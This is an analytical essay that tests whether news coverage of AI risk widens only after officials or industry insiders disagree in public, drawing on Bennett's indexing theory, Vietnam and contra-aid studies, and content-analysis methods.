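# Does News Coverage of AI Risk Follow the Range of Official and Elite Debate?

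## The claim and what would count against it

The political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the theory of indexing in 1990, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*. According to this theory, leading news organisations (the national newspapers, the wire services and the main television networks) match the range of views they treat as credible to the range already voiced by officials with power over the issue. Reporters would therefore quote many sides when officials argue, but once officials agree, critics outside government would mostly drop out of the news or appear as protesters and lawbreakers. Bennett tested the idea on American policy towards Nicaragua, and later researchers applied it mainly to wars.

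The dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to do things like write text, recognise faces or score loan applicants, are a newer subject for the press. The dangers people name range from biased decisions and fraud to the extinction of humanity. If indexing holds here, newspapers begin to treat a position on these dangers that they had ignored or mocked as credible only after powerful people have started to disagree about it in public.

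### Officials and insiders

The claim has a strict and a broad version, depending on who counts as powerful. In the strict version, coverage of AI risk widens only after officials disagree in public. Officials are people in government who can affect the outcome, such as presidents, ministers, legislators, regulators, and military leaders. In the broad version, coverage widens only after officials or insiders disagree in public. Insiders are executives and current and former staff of AI companies, and prominent AI researchers. Coverage that widens after only insiders disagree would refute the strict version but not the broad one, while coverage that widens before either group disagrees would refute both.

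The distinction would matter little for a war, because the government decides whether to fight and employs most of the people who know the plans. But private firms build AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, which puts industry's share at 91.6 per cent. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand and may miss some models, but no plausible number of omissions would close that gap. The companies also hold most of the information. Of that year's 95 notable models, 80 were released without the code used to train them. A legislator who wants to restrict such a model and a reporter who wants to describe it both depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

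Bennett's reasoning gives the broad version some support. He argued that journalists take their cue from people likely to influence how a situation turns out, and with AI that includes the chief executive who picks the release date. But this reasoning fits former employees badly, because someone who resigns over safety gives up that influence, even though they still have their knowledge. If newspapers widen their coverage after such people speak, they are responding to expertise or drama, and calling that "indexing" uses the term more loosely than Bennett did.

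The broad version also risks becoming too easy to satisfy. At almost any date, some AI researcher has publicly contradicted the rest, so if one dissenter is enough to make a split, no newspaper can ever report a disagreement before elites have split over it. Researchers also often owe their prominence to press coverage, which makes the test circular. The remedy is to count only people whose standing predates the coverage in question, such as an executive, an employee of a leading laboratory, or a scientist whom colleagues already ranked near the top of the field.

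Geography also limits the claim. *Unamerican Views* compares how the elite press in the United States, Italy, France and Pakistan covered the attacks of 11 September 2001. It concludes that indexing theory does not apply outside the United States, where national interest and journalistic culture better explain what newspapers print. British or Indian coverage of AI is therefore a weaker test of the theory than American coverage, whether or not it fits.

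### Amount, tone and range

Coverage can change in ways that have nothing to do with indexing. Suppose a newspaper prints 40 stories about AI in March and 80 in April. In both months the people it quotes hold the same three positions: hiring software discriminates and needs audits; chatbots will cost jobs and governments should pay for retraining; existing law is enough. The amount of coverage has doubled, but its range has not changed. If the April stories are also gloomier because critics of hiring software get the headlines, the tone has changed too, but there are still three positions. In May the paper is back to 40 stories, but one of them quotes a senator who wants companies to stop training more powerful systems, and the reporter sets out her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. The amount has halved, but the range has grown to four positions, and this is the only one of these changes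 that counts as widening.

If the newspaper had mentioned the senator's view only to ridicule it, the count would have stayed at three. Something like this happened in 2023, when officials in the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing whether AI threatened human survival. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people weigh risks in public, a Washington Post article that summer described the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk" that came out of thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Readers of that article would learn that the position existed, but would get little sense that a reasonable person could hold it.

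Most research on AI news has measured its amount and tone. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 published studies that found a strong increase in reporting on AI and largely positive evaluations of it. Both findings could be true whether the press quoted two positions or ten. Coverage is industry-led when the events that prompt it and the sources it quotes come mainly from companies, as in the six British outlets covered by the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, where the largest group of sources came from industry. Such coverage can still include a wide range of positions if people in the industry disagree with each other.

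The range of viewpoints needs its own measure, such as the one in Masini and Van Aelst's *Actor diversity and viewpoint diversity* (2017). They counted the distinct viewpoints in each of 642 articles on immigration from six Flemish newspapers, and scored how favourable each article was on a separate scale from −1 to +1. When one paper ran several immigration stories on the same day, the extra stories seldom added a viewpoint. Articles that quoted more kinds of people tended to contain more viewpoints, but an earlier American study that they cite found no such link, so a count of speakers is a poor substitute for a count of positions.

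### Counting positions

What Masini and Van Aelst did is content analysis: sorting a defined set of news items into categories by fixed rules, so that anyone can count and compare them. The people who do the sorting are coders, and the results deserve trust only if another coder with the same rules would reach them too. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain why the coders have to work independently and why the plain percentage of items on which they agree misleads. Some of that agreement is luck. They recommend a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which for two coders comes down to

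α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and labels with no relation to the articles give 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare subjects such as extinction. Suppose 7 per cent of AI articles mention it. Two coders answering "yes" and "no" at random in that proportion would still agree on about 87 articles in 100 and disagree on 13. If two real coders disagree on only 5 in 100, their raw agreement is 95 per cent, but alpha is 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62. That is below 0.667, which is Krippendorff's cut-off according to the statistics guide *Inter-Coder Agreement*. The Flemish study had a similar gap, with a raw agreement score of 0.97 and an average alpha of 0.65. Masini and Van Aelst considered that acceptable, and attributed the low alpha to items that require judgement, above all viewpoints. Counts of positions are therefore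 less reliable than counts of articles.

Researchers now use language models for much of the sorting, with mixed results. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. On 300 harms that people had also sorted, the model scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a model puts items in the wrong category or misses ones that belong there. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 16,312 articles from 27 countries and used more categories. Two human coders reached an alpha of 0.97 with each other, but the model's F1 against them was only 0.60. In both studies, the researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had located, largely because of paywalls and dead links. This weakens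 the studies as evidence about indexing, because many of the leading newspapers that the theory is about charge for access.

### Present harms and extinction risk

The choice of viewpoint categories determines what widening a researcher can detect. Masini and Van Aelst started with eleven categories and merged them into three, so no article could score above three. For AI, the most important distinction is between present harms, meaning damage already occurring such as bias, fraud and job loss, and extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

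Putting different kinds of AI risk in one category hides differences in coverage. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used a single category for AI safety, failures and limitations, which included 20 per cent of the American articles. Within it, left-leaning outlets covered matters like ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets covered loss of control and human extinction. In the 27-country study, where extinction and loss of control had their own category, Allaham and colleagues found it in 7.24 per cent of articles, against 50.6 per cent for societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception. Right-leaning outlets raised it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8). These figures are rough because of the model's errors, and they cannot show when coverage changed because they are averages for January 2022 to October 2024.

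Readers also distinguish AI's catastrophic risks from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophe, and others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits. Answers about the two kinds of danger formed two distinct clusters. Catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment the rated impact of immediate harms fell, but the effect did not reappear in the next. These results don't settle whether coverage of one danger displaces coverage of the other in newspapers, where space is limited, even if readers can be concerned about both.

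Testing who moves first requires a separate record for each AI risk. Suppose legislators disagree about bias in hiring software, and a month later newspapers begin to treat extinction as a serious possibility. A single record of "AI risk" would show coverage widening after officials split, which would count as evidence for the strict version. Separate records would show that no official had yet mentioned extinction.

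### Which came first

Once researchers have dated the positions, they can test the strict and broad versions separately. If officials argue in public about whether the state should license AI laboratories, and newspapers that had ignored licensing then start to quote both camps, that order supports both versions. If staff at an AI company instead break with their employer over licensing, newspapers cover the dispute, and legislators begin to argue only months later, the strict version is wrong about licensing but the broad version could still be right. It counts against both versions if newspapers present a position on AI's dangers as credible while officials and insiders are still silent or united. This could follow a reporter's own investigation, or an accident, leak or hack that no official planned, which researchers call event-driven news.

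Reporters have exposed harms of this kind. Allaham and colleagues point to investigations of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and of the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an automated system helped to wrongly flag families as suspected fraudsters. But to refute the broad version, an investigation must have come out before officials or insiders argued about the harm in public, so checking this requires the dates of both.

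The order of events can rule out an explanation or support it, but cannot prove it. Evaluators use the term "hoop test" for a condition that an explanation must meet to remain possible. BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, gives time order as the example, since a possible cause must come before its effect. If newspapers widen their coverage before officials split, the split did not cause the widening. If they widen it afterwards, the split may have caused it, or something else may have caused both. For example, a startling new chatbot could alarm senators and editors in the same week, and the senators might speak first only by chance.

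It is hardest to tell whether the split or the coverage came first when an insider goes public through a newspaper, because the two appear together. An engineer who posts an open letter has plainly moved first. If a reporter spends three months persuading her to talk, or obtains her memo against her wishes, the reporter is at least partly responsible for making the split public. A researcher also can't learn much about the claim from a case where officials fight and the press pays no attention. The claim is that coverage widens "only after" a public split, which leaves open whether a split is enough to widen it. Such a case would still be a problem for Bennett's indexing theory, which predicts that coverage widens when official debate does.

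A single clear exception would refute the claim that coverage widens "only after" elites split. In a clear exception, the position is new to leading outlets, reporters treat it as credible, and a fair search finds no earlier public split. Bennett himself described what journalists "tend" to do, and one exception would not refute that. Testing the weaker claim, that coverage usually widens after elites split, requires counting every instance of widening, because a few memorable ones could be chosen to support any conclusion. It also requires knowing how often elites split. If officials disagree about AI in nine months out of twelve, a widening unrelated to their disagreement would still fall in a month of disagreement three times out of four. If eight of ten widenings fell in such months, that would be about what chance produces, and the months worth studying would be the three in which officials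 did not disagree.

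## The indexing hypothesis and its first test, 1986 to 1990

Bennett's theory had a forerunner in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of Vietnam coverage by the communications scholar Daniel Hallin. Hallin drew on everything The New York Times published about Vietnam from 1961 to 1965 and on a sample of network television news from 1965 to 1973. He found that journalists had stayed close to official views throughout, and that television turned critical only when the public was already unhappy and political leaders were already divided. His findings contradicted what many Americans, mostly on the political right, believed after the war, which was that journalists had lost it by showing its horrors on television every evening until the public gave up.

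Hallin sorted opinions into three zones by how journalists treat them, as the press critic Jay Rosen explains in *Audience Atomization Overcome* (PressThink, 2009). The zone of consensus holds views that everyone supposedly shares, and reporters covering them feel no duty to quote an opposing side or stay neutral. The zone of legitimate controversy covers elections, legislative debates and other issues that established politicians recognise. On these, reporters quote both camps and keep their own views out. The zone of deviance holds people and views that journalists and mainstream politicians consider unworthy of a hearing, and reporters leave these out or present them as unacceptable.

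In these terms, widening happens when a position moves from the zone of deviance into legitimate controversy. Rosen notes that nobody announces such moves and that editors often could not explain them if asked. In a reply to Rosen, which a centre at the University of Southern California (USC) republished, Hallin wrote that a small number of elite news organisations drew the boundaries in the 1960s and 1970s, taking their cues mainly from political elites in Washington.

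During the Vietnam War, the aim of stopping communism was part of the consensus. In the early 1960s a few correspondents in Saigon wrote so harshly about America's ally, President Ngo Dinh Diem, that President Kennedy suggested that the publisher of the Times transfer one of them, David Halberstam. Yet Pach points out in *The US News Media and Vietnam* that these reporters never questioned the goal of halting communist expansion and wanted stronger American action. According to American Foreign Relations' *Television*, radical opponents of the war often got sceptical or patronising coverage, if they got any, while newscasters usually deferred to commanders and senior policymakers.

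It is less clear whom the press was following. In an interview for Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War* (2018), Hallin called the media "more followers than leaders" and said they had followed the judgements of policymakers, the public and American troops in the field. Of these, only policymakers fit the indexing hypothesis. The Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, is also hard to interpret. A Los Angeles Times review of Hallin's book *The Uncensored War* credits him with showing that reports of Tet rallied Americans behind the war. *Government's Little Helper* (Zaller and Chiu, 1999), a study of how newsmagazines covered foreign policy crises, instead treats Tet as perhaps the most notable case of journalists failing to rally, because reporters quickly began to describe the attacks as a failure of American policy. Both could be right, since bad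 news from a war can make the public more determined.

Pach describes how two reporters contradicted official claims of progress before Tet. In August 1967 Bert Quint of CBS went out with an American infantry unit for ten hours, found no enemy, and told viewers that the war was a stalemate. R. W. Apple had written much the same in the Times the day before. Reporters could evidently judge for themselves how the war was going, but whether they were ahead of officials depends on how many officials privately or publicly agreed with them by then.

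### A rule of thumb for newsrooms

Bennett proposed a general rule, going beyond Hallin's explanation of how one war was covered. Zaller and Chiu credit Bennett as the first to state the rule explicitly and test it systematically. He called it a preliminary hypothesis and admitted that it rested on impressions. He applied it to everyone in a news organisation, from the boardroom down, and to editorials as well as news stories.

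Two of these impressions came from conversations with television journalists. Bennett complained to an ABC News executive about an "analysis" of Central America in which Cuba turned red on a map and sent an arrow to Nicaragua, which also turned red, and the red then spread to El Salvador. The executive defended the piece by saying it accurately described the government's analysis. Later Bennett asked the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw why his network had all but dropped El Salvador after the 1984 election, when little in the country had changed but Congress had settled on a bipartisan policy. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent. These are one critic's recollections and don't prove anything about newsrooms in general, but they show the reasoning Bennett had in mind.

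He thought of indexing as a rule of thumb. A reporter on deadline has to decide quickly whose opinions belong in a story, and under this rule they are the opinions of the government officials who are arguing about the issue. The reporter can defend that choice to a nervous manager or an angry reader. It can even look like good democratic practice, since voters chose these officials, and a responsible journalist might simply report what they say and let the public react. Owners can defend the rule in the same words, and they never have to order anyone to protect the government or the company, because editors who follow it will seldom stray far from either.

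The rule also let Bennett join three older explanations of why officials dominate the news:

- Critics of corporate media, such as Ben Bagdikian, argued that owners' interests shape routine professional decisions about whom to cover. Bennett thought this explained why owners benefit but not how their wishes reach a reporter, and a shared rule of thumb closes that gap.
- Other scholars pointed to an exchange of favours, in which officials get publicity and journalists get a cheap, steady supply of stories. Indexing adds a guide to which officials' quarrels count as a story.
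- A third group held that the press should favour elected officials, and should do so more, to restrain the liberal bias of reporters. Bennett answered that liberal journalists express liberal views only when powerful officials are expressing them too. He gave Vietnam after Tet and Watergate as examples, since the press attacked Richard Nixon in earnest once Democrats in Congress began to consider impeachment.

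Bennett expected journalists to follow the rule without thinking about it and to "just know" what is news. He therefore advised researchers to look for indexing in printed stories rather than in interviews or company manuals, where they would mostly find formal justifications. This makes the theory testable but leaves its mechanism untested, because a reporter who quotes only senators will produce the same article whether the reason is that senators return calls or that voters elected them.

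### Where the rule applies

Bennett limited the hypothesis, and these limits determine what counts as evidence against it. It covers only leading news organisations, because they set professional standards and influence other outlets' agendas. He expected small outlets with an ideological mission or a local audience to deviate from it. He also left out elections, when newspapers print opinion polls that they would ignore in an ordinary policy story.

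In Bennett's account, journalists take the range of debate from "prominent officials and members of institutional power blocs likely to influence the outcome", not from the loudest or most extreme officials. The phrase "institutional power blocs" could be read to include a large company, which would support the broad version of the claim about AI. But Bennett used it mostly for factions in Congress, the White House and the courts, and he counted only government voices as official when he tested the idea. His later essay, *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (2003), refers to conflict among "decisive political players", which is no clearer about whether companies count.

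The indexing hypothesis covers only sources whom reporters treat as credible, and news stories usually portray protesters unfavorably. A photograph of demonstrators being arrested outside a laboratory would therefore not be evidence against the hypothesis.

Bennett allowed one further exception, which is harder to test. When officials are in disarray, with no clear camps, journalists lose their usual guide to whose views to include, and unusual voices get in. He may well be right, but a researcher who finds an outsider quoted respectfully can nearly always find some confusion in government at the time and use it to explain away evidence against the theory. Anyone using the exception should therefore define disarray before looking at the coverage.

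He expected indexing to hold most consistently for military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and macroeconomic policy, because these matter most to large corporations and to the power of the state. He thought editors might follow the pattern less closely on issues that matter little to the corporate economy. AI is a major corporate investment and increasingly a matter of state power, so by this reasoning indexing should be strong in coverage of AI.

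### When the press should look beyond officials

Bennett also offered a standard for judging the press, which he drew from two American traditions. The Federalists wanted government to have room to deliberate without answering to every public passion. Thomas Jefferson wanted newspapers to check a government that might otherwise escape the people's control. Bennett combined these ideas into a guideline that journalists may reasonably give officials a privileged voice unless official debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or there are doubts about whether officials are acting properly. In those cases, he argued, the press should bring polls, opposition groups, academics and independent analysts to the front of its stories.

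The guideline matters for the test because it is an alternative to indexing. While officials are arguing and the public's view is among those they voice, a newspaper will print much the same things under either one. Coverage will differ when officials stop arguing and the public still disagrees, so Bennett needed a case where that had happened.

### The contra study

He found one in the American campaign against Nicaragua. President Reagan's administration supported the contras, an army fighting the country's left-wing Sandinista government, and wanted Congress to fund them. For about three years a majority in the House of Representatives resisted. In April 1985 the House refused a request for $14 million by 248 votes to 180, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split Vote on Aid a Stinging Defeat for the President*. In March 1986 it refused $100 million, most of it for arms, by 222 votes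 to 210, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*.

Then the pressure on the House increased. The president accused opponents of contra aid of being soft on communism, and paid advertisements repeated the charge in the districts of vulnerable members. The chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee described the campaign as "outrageous", and the Speaker of the House called it a key reason the coalition against aid broke up. In late June the House approved the $100 million by 221 votes to 209. A White House (1986) press summary the next morning included a report of "a dramatic shift in sentiment". The Senate approved the aid in August.

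Both of Bennett's exceptions now applied. In the Harris poll, public opposition to the policy had averaged almost 60 per cent and stayed remarkably stable, while opposition in the House had collapsed under a campaign that members of both parties called red-baiting. A newspaper following the guideline would have given more room to polls, critics and the members of Congress who still objected, whereas one following indexing would have reported less opposition as Congress voiced less.

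Bennett tested this on The New York Times from 1 January 1983 to 15 October 1986. The period ended just before the Iran-contra scandal, when the press learned that officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund the contras. He used all 2,148 items listed under "Nicaragua" in the paper's published index (1,860 news articles and 288 editorials or opinion pieces). Two coders read the index's abstract of each item and separately recorded who, if anyone, expressed an opinion on the contra policy and whether the opinion was for, against or mixed. An abstract in which Reagan called the rebels "freedom fighters" counted as one supporting voice from the administration. The coders found 1,177 opinions, agreed on 94 per cent of the labels and settled the rest by discussion.

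The news stories contained 889 of these opinions. American government sources supplied 604, or about two-thirds, and domestic sources outside government supplied 139, many of them from candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries. Polls appeared 30 times, but in headlines only five times. Half of the 30 references date from the first year, and most of those concerned a single poll showing that Americans were confused about which side their government supported. The paper paid less attention to polls as the public became better informed. After Reagan's victory, the few sources outside government almost disappeared from the news.

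For the main test, Bennett divided the period into 17 intervals, most of them ending with an important vote or other action in Congress. For each interval he measured reported congressional opposition, defined as the share of all opinions in the Times that came from officials opposing the policy. (Of 197 such voices, 180 came from Congress.) He also measured opposition on the opinion pages, in two ways. The correlation between congressional and opinion-page opposition was 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would be no linear relation.

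The critical interval ran from 16 April to 28 June 1986 and ended with the House's reversal. Reported congressional opposition fell to 5 per cent of opinions in the news, from an average of 19 per cent in the interval before. It had been between 12 and 31 per cent in all the other intervals with activity in Congress. Opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its previous range, and a few of the paper's own editorials now supported the policy. Three of its regular columnists kept opposing the war, so the fall came from editorials and invited articles. Bennett concluded that the Times had followed Congress when it had the most reason to act as a watchdog.

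### Reported and actual opposition

Bennett measured opposition in Congress from the same newspaper whose coverage he wanted to explain. Zaller and Chiu warn that if the Times had distorted its picture of Congress in a way that suited its editorial line, the study would show a close match between the two even though the paper was not following Congress.

The votes suggest that the problem is real. The share of the House voting against the contras was 58 per cent in April 1985, 51 per cent in March 1986 and 49 per cent in June 1986, when thirteen fewer members voted no than in March. The requests differed in size, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show nothing like a fall from 19 to 5. The Senate was still split in August, when it voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment by Joe Biden that would have opposed using the money until the administration opened direct talks with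 Nicaragua (Voteview, *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 603*).

Bennett's coding rules sharpened the contrast. If the Times reported a vote as a victory for the president, the vote counted as one supporting voice, and the members on the losing side counted only if the paper also mentioned their objections. The critical interval also contained only 108 items, and at the study's average rate of opinions per item, 5 per cent of the opinions comes to two or three voices. Three or four more objections would have brought that share back to the bottom of its normal range.

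The timing is also a problem, because the House did not reverse itself until the last days of the interval. For about ten weeks before that, the Times reported hardly any opposition from a chamber that had rejected the same request in March. Perhaps members up for re-election stopped speaking out once the advertisements began, so the paper had less opposition to report. Perhaps the paper's journalists lost interest first. Bennett could have used the speeches in the *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of debates, to distinguish between these explanations, but did not.

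A defender of indexing could reply that journalists follow people who are likely to influence the outcome, and that opponents who are about to lose have little influence, however many there are. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the prediction. If 209 members of the House oppose a policy, the range of official opinion is still wide, and a newspaper that leaves out their reasons is following the winning side rather than that range. Bennett himself criticised the Times for not giving more space to the members who still objected.

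### What the correlations can bear

The higher correlation, 0.76, may be distorted because Bennett expressed both quantities as shares of the same total, all the opinions in the Times. Suppose that in each of two intervals the paper reports 10 objections from Congress and prints 10 opinion pieces against the policy, while all other opinions rise from 30 to 80. Both shares fall from 20 per cent to 10, although neither count has changed. A president campaigning hard for his policy could easily cause such an increase in other opinions. Using shares can also lower the correlation, since every additional opinion piece raises the total and so reduces Congress's share. Nobody can tell from the correlation alone which effect was larger.

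The figure of 0.63 avoids most of this. It uses a measure in which Bennett subtracted the number of opinion pieces supporting the policy from the number opposing it. He preferred this measure even though it made his case look weaker. He argued that readers expect an opinion page to carry some of both sides, so they learn more from a change in the usual mix than from a change in volume. He also considered the measure steadier when an interval contained few editorials. But with only 17 intervals, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible, by the usual formula, with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. Bennett warned against relying heavily on statistics with so few intervals and put more weight on the patterns in his graphs, where he saw the two kinds of opposition rise and fall together without exception.

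A correlation also cannot show whether the press followed Congress or Congress followed the press. Zaller and Chiu suggest that members of Congress may treat newspaper opinion as a rough guide to public opinion and vote accordingly. Here the circumstances favour Bennett's view that the press follows Congress, because the House's shift in 1986 is well documented as a response to advertising and presidential rhetoric, and there is no sign that softer editorials in the New York Times contributed. But that campaign may also have influenced editors directly, in which case Congress and the Times would have changed together without either leading.

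Bennett's hypothesis concerns the range of views in the news, but his coders recorded only whether each opinion was for, against or mixed. A senator who thought the contras would lose and a church group that considered the whole intervention illegal would both count as "against". In the terms used for AI coverage, this is closer to measuring tone than range. The study shows that the amount of opposition in the Times rose and fell with reported opposition in Congress, but not whether the paper printed arguments that no official was making. It therefore cannot show whether officials set the outer limits of printed opinion or its proportions, two readings of the hypothesis that later researchers separated.

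Bennett coded the index's abstracts instead of full articles, which adds some uncertainty. He chose the index because it was organized mainly around who said what, which made coding simple and reliable. When he compared it with the full text in an electronic archive, he found that it regularly omitted a substantial share of the opinion polls, and he added those by hand. Polls were the main evidence that the public disagreed with Washington, so leaving them out could have seriously biased the test.

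Finally, the study covered one newspaper and one issue. Bennett could not analyse every outlet's coverage of a four-year story, and he chose the Times because other news organisations took more cues from it than from anyone else. His second reason was better. The Times had a reputation for liberal editorials and had opposed this conservative president's policy for years, so if any leading newspaper was going to keep objecting after Congress gave way, it should have been this one. That made the test harder for his theory, and the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that liberal journalists simply print what they believe. But the issue he chose made the test easier, because he most expected journalists to follow officials on foreign and military policy. He wrote that it is a long way from a single case study to a general theory, and that he expected the pattern to vary from one issue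 to another.

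## War coverage after the hypothesis, 1991 to 2010

Bennett's study of the contra debate was vague about how closely a newspaper's coverage must resemble official debate to count as following it. In *Revising the indexing hypothesis*, Althaus, Edy and colleagues (1996) pointed out that different readings of his rule predict very different coverage. They tested these readings on The New York Times's reporting of the American dispute with Libya in 1985 and 1986, which culminated in American air strikes on Libya in retaliation for terrorist attacks.

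### Two ways to match official debate

Under the limits standard, which the research literature calls "parametric", officials set the range of opinion that gets reported, and journalists choose how much space to give each view within it. Under the proportional standard, each view's share of coverage matches its share among officials.

Suppose officials make 80 statements for an air strike, 20 against it, and none for a third course, such as offering the other country a deal. A researcher then sorts 100 statements from a newspaper in the same way.

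| Newspaper's statements (for, against, third course) | Limits standard | Proportional standard |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 20, 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 50, 50, 0 | Passes | Fails: critics get two and a half times their share |
| 100, 0, 0 | Passes, because nothing falls outside the limits | Fails: critics have vanished |
| 76, 19, 5 | Fails: five statements back a course no official supports | Nearly passes |

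The 100-to-nothing mix stays inside the limits of official debate but clearly does not match it, so a stricter form of the limits standard would also require every official view to appear somewhere.

The proportional standard needs some tolerance. If 80 percent of official statements were supportive, a newspaper that drew 100 of them at random would print between about 72 and 88 supportive ones 95 percent of the time. The result also depends on whether the researcher counts statements or officials, since a president who repeats himself at forty rallies adds forty statements but only one official. The limits standard needs no such tolerance. A single respectful quotation for a third course, outside the official debate, violates it. This makes the standard easy to refute, but it also means that one coder's mistake could refute it wrongly.

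The claim about AI coverage concerns the limits on which views appear, so a newspaper that only gives existing critics more room has not widened its range. Bennett's correlations came closer to testing whether views receive coverage in proportion to their share of official debate.

### Libya and the power to get in the way

Althaus and colleagues found that Times reporters gave too little attention to some American elite voices and overplayed others. According to Zaller and Chiu's summary of the study, reporters neglected unusual policy options that members of Congress favoured but the administration did not take seriously. They gave disproportionate attention to any talk in Congress of the War Powers Act, a 1973 law that restricts a president's use of force without congressional approval, because Congress might have acted under it. Foreign governments got much more attention than members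 of Congress did.

Foreign governments could obstruct the administration in ways that a single senator could not. France refused to let the American bombers cross its airspace. Reporters also seem to have sought out foreign sources for opinions against the dominant policy. Whether that breaks the limits standard depends on whose officials count. If only Americans count, a foreign minister's objection that nobody in Washington shared would fall outside the limits. But Bennett had said that journalists follow people likely to influence the outcome, which includes a government that can close its airspace to the bombers.

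Zaller and Chiu use the Libya case to distinguish two habits. In source indexing, reporters write up what they hear from people who know the subject. In power indexing, they give the most weight to people who can predict or affect what happens next. Zaller and Chiu think Libya fits power indexing. They cite a similar finding by Robert Entman and Benjamin Page, that reporters covering Senate hearings before the 1991 Gulf War favoured the administration's witnesses because those witnesses would help decide whether the country fought.

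The Libya findings therefore amend Bennett's hypothesis rather than contradict it. To test the amended version, a researcher has to decide who had power before looking at the coverage, or else any prominent critic can be declared powerful afterwards. Althaus and colleagues left open whether the presence of foreign critics reflected independent journalism or the critics' own influence. Power indexing also supports the broad version of the claim about AI, because company executives have power over the outcome too.

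### Forty-two crises

Zaller and Chiu wanted to measure Congress's position without relying on the press coverage they were trying to explain. They took 39 emergencies between 1945 and 1991 from a standard history of American foreign policy, all cases in which the United States used, threatened or considered military force or aid. They dropped three because Congress was away and one because it overlapped with the Libya bombing. For 11 of the remaining 35 they used votes in Congress, and for 22 they used speeches in the *Congressional Record*. The other two were the Soviet takeover of Poland in 1945 and President Kennedy's dispatch of military advisers to Vietnam in 1961. Congress knew about both and made no speeches, so they counted its silence as consent.

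To measure press coverage, the study used 25 paragraphs per crisis from Time and Newsweek. Three students judged whether each paragraph would make a middle-of-the-road American more or less inclined to use force. The correlation between the magazines and Congress was 0.63, the same as the lower of Bennett's two figures.

This left the possibility that Congress was following the magazines. Zaller and Chiu had hoped to measure coverage just before and just after Congress took a position, but they gave up because in some crises, such as the start of the Korean War, Congress reacted too fast, and in others Congress and the magazines had agreed for so long that it was unclear which took the position first. They tried an indirect test instead. Cautious members of Congress can avoid making speeches but not voting, so if caution made them copy the press, votes should match coverage better than speeches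 do. Speeches matched slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The test is not decisive, as Zaller and Chiu acknowledge.

The magazines also became less hawkish after military setbacks, in crises that dragged on, and when America attacked a weak opponent, regardless of opinion in Congress. In 1964, when the administration reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the House backed the president unanimously, and the magazines scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is entirely hawkish. During the Tet offensive of 1968, only 16 per cent of congressional speeches were hawkish, and the magazines scored 0.31, a fall of 0.57. In Zaller and Chiu's model, Congress accounts for 0.25 points of the expected fall and the circumstances, chiefly the setback and the length of the war, account for 0.37. Zaller and Chiu chose these factors after exploring the data, so the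 close fit makes the model look better than it is, though reporters could see for themselves that Tet had gone badly.

The larger surprise was that the link with Congress was only about a fifth as strong as before in seven crises added from the 1990s. The type of opponent explained the difference. In crises involving communist opponents, a ten-point rise in Congress's hawkish share went with a rise of about eight points in the magazines' score. In all other crises, including those during the Cold War, the score rose by less than two points. One student did the coding for this comparison and also coded the 1990s speeches. If his impression of one had influenced the other, the link should have appeared stronger than it really was.

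A result like that contradicts the proportional standard. What it means for the limits standard is less clear, because the students rated the slant of paragraphs and did not list the positions in them. Zaller and Chiu saw the widest gap between the magazines and political authority in the case of Haiti in 1994. Opponents of military action made 81 per cent of the congressional speeches, while the magazines supported invasion. But President Clinton also supported it, so the magazines were siding with one branch of government against the other.

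Somalia is a better exception, and the clearest example of independent coverage. In December 1992 President Bush sent troops there to protect food deliveries, and Time and Newsweek became sharply doubtful. They quoted relief workers and a Western diplomat who asked what would happen once the convoys were safe. The magazines were right about the problems that led to an American humiliation the next year. However, Congress was out of session when the troops went in, so Zaller and Chiu could not measure its opinion and left the case out of their statistics. The extent of official debate is therefore unknown.

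They suggest that fear explains the Cold War pattern. Reporters who were unsure of themselves and afraid of undermining the government in a confrontation with communists printed the story that political authorities wanted. After the Cold War, reporters still depended on sources but chose them from a wider circle. If that is right, indexing should be strongest when journalists feel ignorant and national survival seems to be at stake.

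Zaller and Chiu themselves raise another difficulty with the whole set of crises, because presidents help decide which disputes become crises. A president who expects Congress and the press to object may let an incident pass, and researchers then never list it. North Korea's seizure of the American ship Pueblo in 1968 may be an example. The listed crises will therefore show more agreement between press and government than a fair sample of incidents would.

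### When Washington agrees

*Debating War and Peace* (Mermin, 1999) provides the strongest support for the limits standard. Mermin examined newspaper and television reporting of American action in Grenada, Panama, Libya, the Gulf, Somalia and Haiti. He found that when nobody in Washington disputed a policy, the news contained no debate about it. Journalists criticised how the government carried out its policy, but rarely the policy itself unless someone inside the government had already done so. He also named critics outside Washington whom reporters could have quoted in particular cases, which answers the objection that there may have been none to quote.

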